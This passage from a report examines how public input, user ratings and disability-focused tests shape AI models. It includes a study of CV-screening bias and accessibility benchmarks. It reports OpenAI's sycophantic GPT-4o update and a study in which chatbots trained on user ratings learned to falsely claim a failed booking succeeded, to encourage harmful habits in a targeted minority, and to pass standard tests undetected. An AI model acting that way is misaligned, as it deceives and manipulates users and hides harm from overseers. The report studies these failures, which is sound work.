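The public's constitution did not make the model less capable or noticeably less helpful. Bias fell most for disability and physical appearance, perhaps partly because of the accessibility principle. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) called the overall difference in bias "clear but small". It reported no significant difference in harmlessness, while the later paper found a barely significant difference in favour of Anthropic's constitution. The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which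 a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, a difference few users would notice.

The models also differed in tone. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model more often refused to answer opinion-poll questions about politics, probably because its principles called for impartiality. As a result, its answers matched Americans' views slightly less well, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues chose some prompts to bring out differences, so the moon-landing example does not show how often the two models would disagree in ordinary use.

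The matched training makes this one of the cleanest tests of whether public input changes a chatbot, but the test may understate how much public input can change one. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic later called using the same prompts "likely a mistake". The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The people who rated the models came from a paid-work platform, so the experiment did not establish whether the 1,002 participants would have preferred the model trained on their principles.

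### What reached later versions of Claude

Rather than adopting the public's constitution, Anthropic took one principle from the exercise and added it to the rules used to train Claude 3, released in March 2024. The principle was an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to disabled people. *The Claude 3 Model Family* says that most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic credited the addition with reducing stereotype bias, but Claude 3 differed from earlier models in many other ways, so comparing their scores would not show how much the principle contributed.

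In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the short list with a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. Anthropic still trains its models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, towards the document's values. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the new constitution does not mention the 2023 experiment. He argues that Anthropic's researchers showed that democratic input works and that its product side ignored them. The second claim is too harsh, because Anthropic used one principle from the experiment for Claude 3 in 2024. But one principle is little to take from 95 ideas, and Anthropic has not published a second experiment of this kind.

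Anthropic has since consulted more selectively. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training. One discussion, about how a mentor can act as a person's external conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The discussion influenced the research, but Anthropic chose whom to invite and which idea to try.

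### Supplying data and having a say

People who supply data can change a model a great deal without having any say over it. Recordings from Euphonia's participants cut errors by about a third, but Google's researchers decided how much weight to give the recordings, and only Google can decide whether such a model reaches customers. The 77 people who filmed their belongings for ORBIT were in a similar position. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI expressed views about how a model should behave, but the measured effect was small and Anthropic kept the final decision. OpenAI also kept the final decision in its later collective alignment exercise.

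In the Illinois project, the university decides who may use the recordings, and users must agree not to try to identify anyone. If a participant withdraws, researchers must leave that person's recordings out of future experiments, but they do not have to retrain models that have already learned from them. The partner organisations influenced how the project collected speech, which made it easier for people to take part, but they gained no authority over the companies' products.

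Callyope, a French company that entered the competition, develops models that monitor patients' mental health and cognitive symptoms from their speech. One of its founders told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that the advances had given its model more precise transcripts for assessing symptoms. The consent form allows commercial use, and many participants may welcome better medical tools. Others may have wanted a phone that understood them, and may be less comfortable helping software assess people's minds.

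The university could give contributors more influence through the agreement that companies sign to get the data. The agreement could require each company to publish its product's error rate for every condition, before and after using the recordings, and could let the partner organisations vote on new kinds of use. People with Down syndrome could then find out whether their recordings had made a product work better for them, and their representatives could object to a use before it began.

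## How user feedback reaches a model, and whose is missing

Few people will record their speech for a dataset or help to write a chatbot's rules, but chatbot users can generally rate the answers they get. OpenAI and Meta have trained models on such ratings, and doing so made the models more agreeable and in some ways worse. The ratings leave out people who don't use the product, cannot operate the rating buttons or don't bother to press them.

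### What the companies collect

ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Gemini has "Good response" and "Bad response" options, and users can add a reason, a comment and files, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Meta lets people like or dislike an answer from Meta AI and has a form for reporting a source or link that the chatbot used. The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot has a flag under each answer and a "Give feedback" option in the settings.

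The company usually gets much more than the rating. When a ChatGPT user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it.

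Google collects the most context with user feedback. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting normally stops Google from using a person's future chats to improve its models. But if that person then sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

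Companies have other ways of hearing from users:

| Channel | What the company collects | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comments | Usually the conversation as well as the rating | Yes, at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Abuse reports in Google's office apps | The prompts, the answer, and any emails or documents that Gemini used | Google says only that reports help to make Gemini safer and more accurate |
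| OpenAI's support desk | The conversation with support | Yes, if the user has left training switched on |
| Ordinary Copilot conversations | What users type, say and upload | Yes, unless the user opts out or belongs to an excluded group |
| Outside researchers who study Copilot conversations | Findings on, for example, how people search for extremist content | Microsoft mentions better detection of harm, not training |

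Microsoft is less specific about ratings. Its *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) said that the company's models could learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings combined across users. Meta says that when a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta may use their feedback and messages to improve that AI.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic do not promise in their instructions or privacy notices to tell users what happened to their ratings. For example, a user who reports that Copilot invented a bus timetable learns only that Microsoft reviews feedback.

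Some feedback never reaches the developer. Microsoft lets an employer's IT department switch off feedback in the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot. Google requires people to sign in before they can rate Gemini and does not let users with school accounts add comments. OpenAI does not collect feedback by default from organisations that build on its models, so a complaint made inside another company's app may reach only that company.

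### From a click to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, gives an unusually full account of how ratings can change a chatbot. It uses the heart reactions that people leave on Meta AI's answers. A heart has to pass through seven steps to affect the chatbot, and it can drop out at any of them.

1. The user holds a finger on an answer and chooses the heart. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one.
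2. The company stores the heart with the conversation. If it deletes the record before the next round of training, the heart has no effect.
3. The company selects and filters the data. Meta used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, since a normal million would contain only about 1,000. It also tried to filter out unsafe examples, because users rarely reward a refusal even when refusing is right. This barely helped, so Meta kept most of them.
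4. The company turns each rating into something a model can learn from. Paid raters usually compare two answers to the same question, but a user has normally seen only one. The company can produce a second answer for comparison or use a yes-or-no label. Meta used labels, giving an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not.
5. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the label.
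6. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt (four in Meta's case), and training moves it towards the ones that score highest. Meta also scored answers for helpfulness and safety. If the company gives hearts no weight, they change nothing.
7. The company tries the new version on some of its users and decides whether to release it.

In the fifth step, the reward model gives each answer a probability p of getting a heart. If y is the true label, the penalty for a wrong prediction is

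−y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Suppose the model gives an answer a 10% chance of getting a heart. The penalty is about 2.3 if the answer got one and about 0.1 if it did not. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible.

Meta's reward model learned from the same label, 0, whether a user disliked the answer, liked it but moved on, or wanted to leave a heart but could not manage the long press.

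Han and colleagues then tested three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how heavily hearts counted in training. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised hearts from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 answers. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

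Meta chose hearts partly because they predict whether people come back. When new users gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of the chatbot's answers on their first day, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. But people can return to a product that is bad for them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so people who use the chatbot as a companion probably influenced it more than people who use it to check facts.

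Ratings can also influence a release without being used to train the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores closely tracked changes in how many hearts users left (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues suggest using these scores, along with other checks, to stop the release of a version users would like less.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For example, it might have encouraged a user who was about to quit a job in a rage.

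The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of users. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

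A few expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company went with the users' ratings and later said this was "the wrong call". User approval had therefore influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it.

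The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

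OpenAI then announced several changes to its process. It would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if users' ratings were good;
- give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model;
- let volunteers try some versions before the general release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

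These changes address the failure directly, because testers' doubts can now outweigh good ratings. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right, because a company can have staff look for faults in answers that users disliked, which is much safer than training a model to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible.

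### Experiments with users' reactions

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

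In another test, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from information about their character. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, so a company relying on them could have released the chatbot.

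Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing safety examples into the training, but the harmful behaviour largely survived even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

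The simulated users were easier to exploit than most real people, and the researchers designed the settings to bring out the problem. The experiment shows what training on ratings can do but does not measure how often it happens in commercial products. The result about the 2% still matters for any small group of users, because a model can treat them badly while its average rating rises.

People also give feedback without pressing a button, for instance by typing "that's wrong" or asking the same question again. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such reactions in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. This kind of feedback is far more common than hearts from Meta's users, which went to one answer in 1,000, but it is harder to collect.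 An automatic detector found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

Praise was a particularly poor guide because some users praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests. A company that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model write new answers, trained small models on those answers, and tested the small models on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more complex tasks (WildBench). The scores below are for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with training data from the WildChat collection.

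| Extra training | Short questions | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the content of the complaints helped the model with short questions but made it worse at complex tasks. One possible reason is that the complex tasks came with clear instructions, while the training taught the model to guess at wishes users had not stated.

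A newer study found more value in user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it.

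They also found that AI judges, which many researchers use to compare answers, often missed the improvement. In real cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so their tests may have underestimated the value of complaints.

However, the two studies differ in what they tested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints improves answers to other people. The success rates on real conversations are also approximate, because people checking a sample often disagreed with the automatic verdict on whether a revision had worked. They agreed with it much more often when the researchers had deliberately put errors into the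 answers, and complaints helped there too.

### Whose ratings are missing

Even a perfect method of learning from ratings would favour the people who leave them. In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, 1% of whom use screen readers. If 0.5% of these 10,000 people leave a rating, compared with 2% of everyone else, the company receives 50 ratings from screen-reader users and 19,800 from others. Screen-reader users therefore supply only about 0.25% of the ratings, although they are 1% of the users.

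More generally, if a group makes up a share g of users and rates at rate a, while everyone else rates at rate b, its share of the ratings is

ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

Now suppose the company starts answering many questions with charts. Approval among sighted users rises from 80% to 81%, while approval among screen-reader users falls from 80% to 20%. Overall approval rises from 80% to 80.8%. The release test would look like a success, although the product had become far less useful to 10,000 people.

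The company could count each screen-reader user's rating four times, which would raise the group's share of the ratings to 1%. But weighting does not make 50 opinions more reliable. If 80% of the 50 approved, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Even with correct weighting, the group's ratings would barely change the overall average, so the company would have to look at them separately. It would also have to know who uses a screen reader, which websites generally cannot detect. This protects blind people's privacy, but it means the company cannot separate their ratings unless they volunteer the information.

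There is little public evidence on whether the rating buttons work with screen readers, so the lower rating rate in the example is an assumption. A tester could check the buttons in a few minutes by using a keyboard and screen reader to rate an answer and send a comment. Meta's heart requires a long press, which may be hard for someone with a tremor. Copilot's app also uses a long press for reports but offers the flag as an alternative.

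Privacy concerns may discourage some disabled people from giving feedback even if the feedback buttons work for them. A sighted person can read a hospital letter without showing it to Google, but a blind person might use Gemini to read it. If she has Keep Activity turned off but asks Gemini for a recipe later that day and rates the answer, Google can collect the letter as well.

A company can also filter out a minority's needs after receiving the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model filter users' complaints, keeping only those that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9% of the complaints. In one of their examples of what to leave out, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The filter is sensible for a recipe, but it might also discard a blind user's request for a list instead of a table, even though thousands of other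 people need the same thing.

People who do not use a product cannot rate its answers. They include job applicants screened by an employer's software and blind people who gave up on a chatbot that did not work with their screen reader. Analysing more conversations would not show what they need either.

Privacy rules create other gaps. Microsoft does not train its models on Copilot conversations from users under 18, people who have not signed in, or anyone in Brazil, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam, Israel or mainland China. These exclusions protect people's privacy, which teenagers should not have to give up to get a better chatbot. But Microsoft needs another way to learn how well Copilot works in Nigerian English, such as paying people in Nigeria to test it.

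### Reports that require an answer

Requiring companies to answer feedback can make it more useful. Security researchers who report a software flaw normally get a case number and a decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to tell people the outcome of their reports of illegal content, though it is unclear how far this covers a chatbot's private answers. European data-protection law also lets people ask a company to correct false information about them, and the company must normally reply within a month. Google accepts such requests about Gemini.

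A similar system for chatbots could let a user report that the product had treated a group unfairly or failed with a screen reader. The company would have to reply by a deadline and say whether it had changed the model, changed something else or done nothing, and why. It would also publish the totals for each kind of problem. This would fill the gap in ordinary support forms that staff describe, and create a record of what changed.

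The most obvious difficulty is volume. If a chatbot answered a billion messages a day and users rated one in 1,000, it would receive a million ratings daily. Nobody could investigate them all, so the duty to reply should cover detailed reports of harm, not every thumbs-down. The company could group similar reports and send the same answer to everyone who made them.

Privacy is a harder problem because a company needs some way to reach the person who complained. Anthropic removes user IDs and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from users' accounts, which protects people but makes it difficult to reply. A company could instead give each report a random code, which the user could enter later to see the result. This would let the company reply without attaching a name to the report, although the conversation might still identify the person.

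Companies also have reason to worry about abuse. People could send thousands of false reports to make a chatbot favour a political party, and a detailed explanation of why a filter failed could help someone evade it. Security teams deal with similar risks by checking whether they can reproduce a fault and holding back technical details until they have fixed it. A company could do the same with user feedback, and treat the number of complaints as a reason to investigate rather than a vote on what the model should do.

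A company could check reports from organisations more easily than individual ones. A blind people's association could collect 50 members' complaints about charts, repeat the same questions with several screen readers, and send the company the results in one report. This would still miss people who belong to no organisation, but it would include some who had given up on the product and would never have rated it.

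## Tests of released products with and for disabled people

People who cannot use a product or have given up on it are unlikely to send feedback through its buttons, but researchers can include them in tests. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI models recognise what is in blind people's photographs, how the models portray and judge disabled people, and whether the web pages the models write are accessible. Others have asked disabled people about the assistants they use. All of these studies found serious failures, although many disabled people rely on the products anyway.

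### Photographs taken by blind people

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that many other image systems build on. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To identify an object, it compares the picture with a set of possible labels and picks the closest. The researchers, nearly all from Microsoft, ran 25 versions of CLIP on four collections of images. Two of the collections came from blind and low-vision people, including the ORBIT videos of their own belongings, and the other two came from the web.

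CLIP's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average for blind people's pictures, with a gap of 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst. The collections also show different objects, so photo quality cannot explain the whole gap. A comparison within ORBIT avoids part of this problem, because blind people filmed everything in it. CLIP recognised 58.9% of everyday objects, such as keys, but only 41.8% of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%.

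The likely cause is the training data. Captions in three large public datasets mentioned the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Versions of CLIP trained on more data recognised more of both, but the gap stayed about the same, so collecting more of the same web pages would probably not close it. Providing five example pictures of each object almost closed it, raising accuracy to 86.2% for assistive objects and 88.3% for everyday ones, but a gap of nearly 15 points remained in cluttered scenes. Find My Things takes a similar approach by asking users to film their belongings.

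The weakness carried over to DALL-E 2, an image generator that used CLIP. It drew the right everyday object in 74 of 80 pictures, but the right assistive object in 18 of 80. When asked for a guide cane, it tended to draw a walking stick.

Massiceti and colleagues suggested remedies but did not report that any developer had changed a model. Microsoft later agreed to get training videos from Be My Eyes, which fits the researchers' diagnosis, but no public test shows how much the videos helped.

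In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four newer models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. They checked every description by hand and accepted only those that named the right product, brand and variety, so describing grilled chicken as fried chicken counted as wrong.

| Model | Clear photographs | Photographs with any fault | Photographs with several faults |
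|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The most common faults in the photographs were blur, poor framing and rotation. The researchers left out pictures in which they could not identify the product themselves, so a sighted helper could have answered every question that the models got wrong. The models would probably score lower on an unselected set of blind people's photographs.

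These scores cannot be compared with CLIP's to show a trend, because CLIP chose from a list of labels and the newer models had to write a full description. Garg and colleagues have released the dataset of photographs, but nobody seems to have published results on it for the successors to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Stereotypes in text and pictures

In 2023 Gadiraju and other researchers, several of them at Google, held focus groups in which disabled people discussed a language model's output. Participants found it subtly offensive and reductive, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026). Mack and colleagues did similar work on image models in 2024, and their paper's title includes the complaint that the models "only care to show us the wheelchair". *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that the images in that study often showed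 disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users, and sometimes made the equipment more visible than the person. It also describes a separate experiment in which four popular image models showed disabled people as elderly, sad and in wheelchairs disproportionately often.

Later researchers have mostly built new tests instead of repeating these. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) introduced the newest test for images, INCLUDE-BENCH, in July. For text, *AccessEval* (2025) gave 21 models pairs of questions, one neutral and one that mentioned a disability. Answers to the questions that mentioned a disability had more factual errors, a more negative tone and more stereotypes.

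There is little sign that the Google focus groups changed a Google model, but they influenced a test at Microsoft. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) drew on the stereotypes the groups had identified. They also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Disabled contributors and red-teaming specialists then agreed on 12 kinds of harm, and the disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they did not find meaningful. This counts as collaborating, one of the four levels of participation, though people outside work had less chance to take part.

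The team put 175 prompts to three models. About half were deliberately provocative, and the rest were ordinary requests, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. One answer included advice to touch the hot pan, which is dangerous but contains no offensive words. Two people from a group of four with experience of disability judged each answer, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

They judged 32.0% of the answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick harmful, compared with 22.9% for xAI's Grok-3 and 16.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Even the ordinary requests drew harmful answers about 14% of the time. Prompts about blindness and low vision drew them most often, at 37.3%, compared with 17.5% for prompts about neurodiversity and learning. Two automatic filters for abusive content caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers.

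The exact rates depend heavily on who judges the answers. The two raters disagreed on 27% of the answers, and they agreed least about whether an answer showed pity or ignored a relevant disability. The person who settled the disagreements had no experience of disability and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters who had such experience.

Microsoft's model, Phi-4, had the lowest rate, but Kim and colleagues do not mention any change to it or a later model as a result of the test. They acknowledge that working for a developer may have led them, consciously or not, to describe harms in ways the company could easily address. They plan to release the prompts in open-source testing software. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so a rerun with newer models would be useful.

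Models may have become better at explaining ableism, but the evidence is weak. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared AI systems with 130 disabled people who assessed 200 online comments. Kim and colleagues cite it as showing that the systems underestimated harm. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants agreed equally with notes by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. They preferred GPT-4o's notes for their consistent, accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. The two studies used different tasks, so better models are only one possible explanation for the different results.

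### Screening job applications

A stereotype can keep someone from getting a job if an employer asks a chatbot to rank applicants. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested this with the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled computer science student. They made a second version with four additions that each named a disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. These additions made the second CV stronger, so a fair system should have ranked it higher.

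The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two CVs ten times for each disability, using a real advertisement for a research job. They then repeated the test with a custom version of GPT-4 given written instructions to avoid ableism and follow principles of disability justice.

| Disability named in the CV | Times GPT-4 put it first, out of 10 | Times it came first with the instructions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
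| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

GPT-4's explanation for one low ranking described the candidate's research as too narrow because it centred on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the research was the same in both CVs. In separate checks, GPT-4 did not rank CVs lower for listing extra awards unconnected with disability, which suggests that the mention of disability caused the lower rankings.

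The overall bias is clear, but ten trials are too few to rank the disabilities reliably. A score of five out of ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The study also used only one person's CV and one job. The instructions helped greatly, except for depression, but they did not change the underlying model, and an employer who did not know about the bias would have no reason to add them.

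Researchers have since tested newer models for disability bias in hiring. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) had five small models choose between candidates who differed only in whether they disclosed a disability. *ABLEIST* (2025) looked for bias in hiring scenarios that models wrote. Neither repeated the GPT-4 experiment, so they cannot show whether the bias found there has shrunk.

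*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same résumé test for race and gender bias on models released between 2023 and 2026. The gap between men and women was 5.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 1.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and too small to distinguish from zero for GPT-5.4 mini. The newer DeepSeek V3.1 still had a gap of 2.1 points. Researchers could do the same for disability by running Glazko and colleagues' CVs through each new release, preferably with more than ten trials.

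### Web pages that AI writes

Inaccessible websites written by AI models can shut out disabled people who never use AI themselves. The AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) estimates how often models will produce such sites. The foundation behind Global Accessibility Awareness Day launched it with the software company ServiceNow in May 2025. The checker prompts each model for 28 kinds of web page without mentioning accessibility, then uses a program called axe-core to find faults in the pages.

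For each kind of fault on a page, the score is

w × (1 + k × log₂ N),

where N is the number of times the fault occurs, w is its seriousness and k limits how much repeats count. A form field without a label has a w of 5, because it can stop a screen-reader user completely. Text with too little contrast has a w of 2 and a k of 0.33. One unlabelled field therefore adds 5 points, and 64 pieces of low-contrast text add about 6. A model's final score is the median across the 28 pages, and lower is better.

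| Model, January 2026 | AIMAC score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5.42 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 6.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.65 |

OpenAI's coding model improved slightly, from 3.53 for GPT-5.1 Codex to 3.05 for GPT-5.2 Codex. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 and came last of 37 models, even though it was far more capable in general. Google already distributes axe-core inside Lighthouse, its tool for checking websites, so it could have found these faults before release.

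Later results cover individual kinds of page and vary too much to establish a trend. On one kind, AIMAC detected no serious faults in GPT-5.4's pages and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 3.85. On gaming pages, the same Claude model scored 15.12.

Microsoft's *a11y llm eval report* covers eight models and 32 tasks. Without instructions about accessibility, 12% of the results passed, and the best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 25%. Basic instructions raised the pass rate by up to 48.5 percentage points. A "skill", a file of more detailed guidance that a coding agent can consult, raised it by up to 88.1 points. *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, a post about the same project, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed by default.

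These models evidently contain a lot of knowledge about accessibility, but their output rarely reflects it unless someone asks. A developer could change that default in post-training. Microsoft's instructions and skill help people who use them but don't change the models.

The most recent test, from November 2026, used whole websites instead of single pages. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 sites, each a version of a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max. Although 80 of the sites passed every test of whether their features worked, none was fully accessible, and all had text with too little contrast. The agents mentioned accessibility in nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, but they did not check for it in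 any run.

Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.9 out of 100 for accessibility, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 84.8, although OpenAI's models had led the January ranking. Claude may have improved, or the new test may have suited it better.

Giving the agents a general accessibility skill raised the average score on 24 matched sites from 88.1 to 92.1, but the score for working features fell from 97.4 to 78.4. Better labels on a meal planner are little help to a blind person if it no longer saves her recipes. Some agents also gave buttons screen-reader descriptions that did not match their visible text, which can stop people who control a computer by voice from selecting them.

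Three blind testers tried three of the sites, each built with and without the skill, and reported 38 problems without it and 32 with it. Their reports did not match the automated counts closely. On the travel site, software found faults in 25 elements, but each tester reported only two or three problems. On the meal planner, software found faults in 15 elements, and the testers reported between five and ten problems. One likely reason is that low contrast makes no difference to someone listening to a page. Three testers is a small sample, but the results show why a company should not rely on an automated score to judge whether blind people can use a site.

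### What disabled users report

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025. About 77% used AI at least weekly to identify products, most often through Be My AI or Microsoft's Seeing AI. Roughly two-thirds said they would mostly use AI, rather than a person, to read a food label or identify toiletries. For personal tasks, 56% preferred to use only AI, often because asking someone would be embarrassing.

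Other groups report benefits too. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* summarises earlier studies in which blind users called generative AI "the king of knowledge" and autistic workers relied on a chatbot for help with communication. People who use communication aids found that language models could both help and hinder them.

Small mistakes reported in the survey often had serious consequences. One person's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Others received the wrong name for a medicine. More than 45% of respondents said they would mostly rely on AI to read a medicine label, despite warnings from several of the tools, and more than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Respondents complained most often about missing details, such as the colour of a lipstick or the kind of beans in a tin.

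Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Be My AI could tell users that a picture was unclear, but some still did not know whether to change the light, the angle or their distance from the object. One respondent pointed out that many users had been blind since birth and needed to know how to fix a photograph. Better guidance while users are taking the picture could therefore improve the results without changing the model.

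The survey accepted only people who regularly used AI to describe images, and over 80% of respondents had a degree. It is good evidence of what committed users like and dislike, but it leaves out people who tried the tools and stopped. Half of the respondents still used sighted interpreters or volunteers every week to identify products, and more than half preferred human help when safety mattered most.

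### Separating a programme's effect from general progress

If the next version of Seeing AI reads more labels correctly, the improvement may come from Microsoft's accessibility work, or it might have happened anyway. In the CLIP study, larger training sets made CLIP better at recognising guide canes, although nobody had enlarged the sets for that purpose. A company that published only its accuracy on guide canes could mistake such an improvement for a result of its accessibility programme.

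Measuring the gap between groups is useful, but a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that the developer tried to help blind people. GPT-4.1 already identified 98.5% of products in clear photographs, so it had almost no room to improve there, and any general progress on blurred pictures would narrow the gap.

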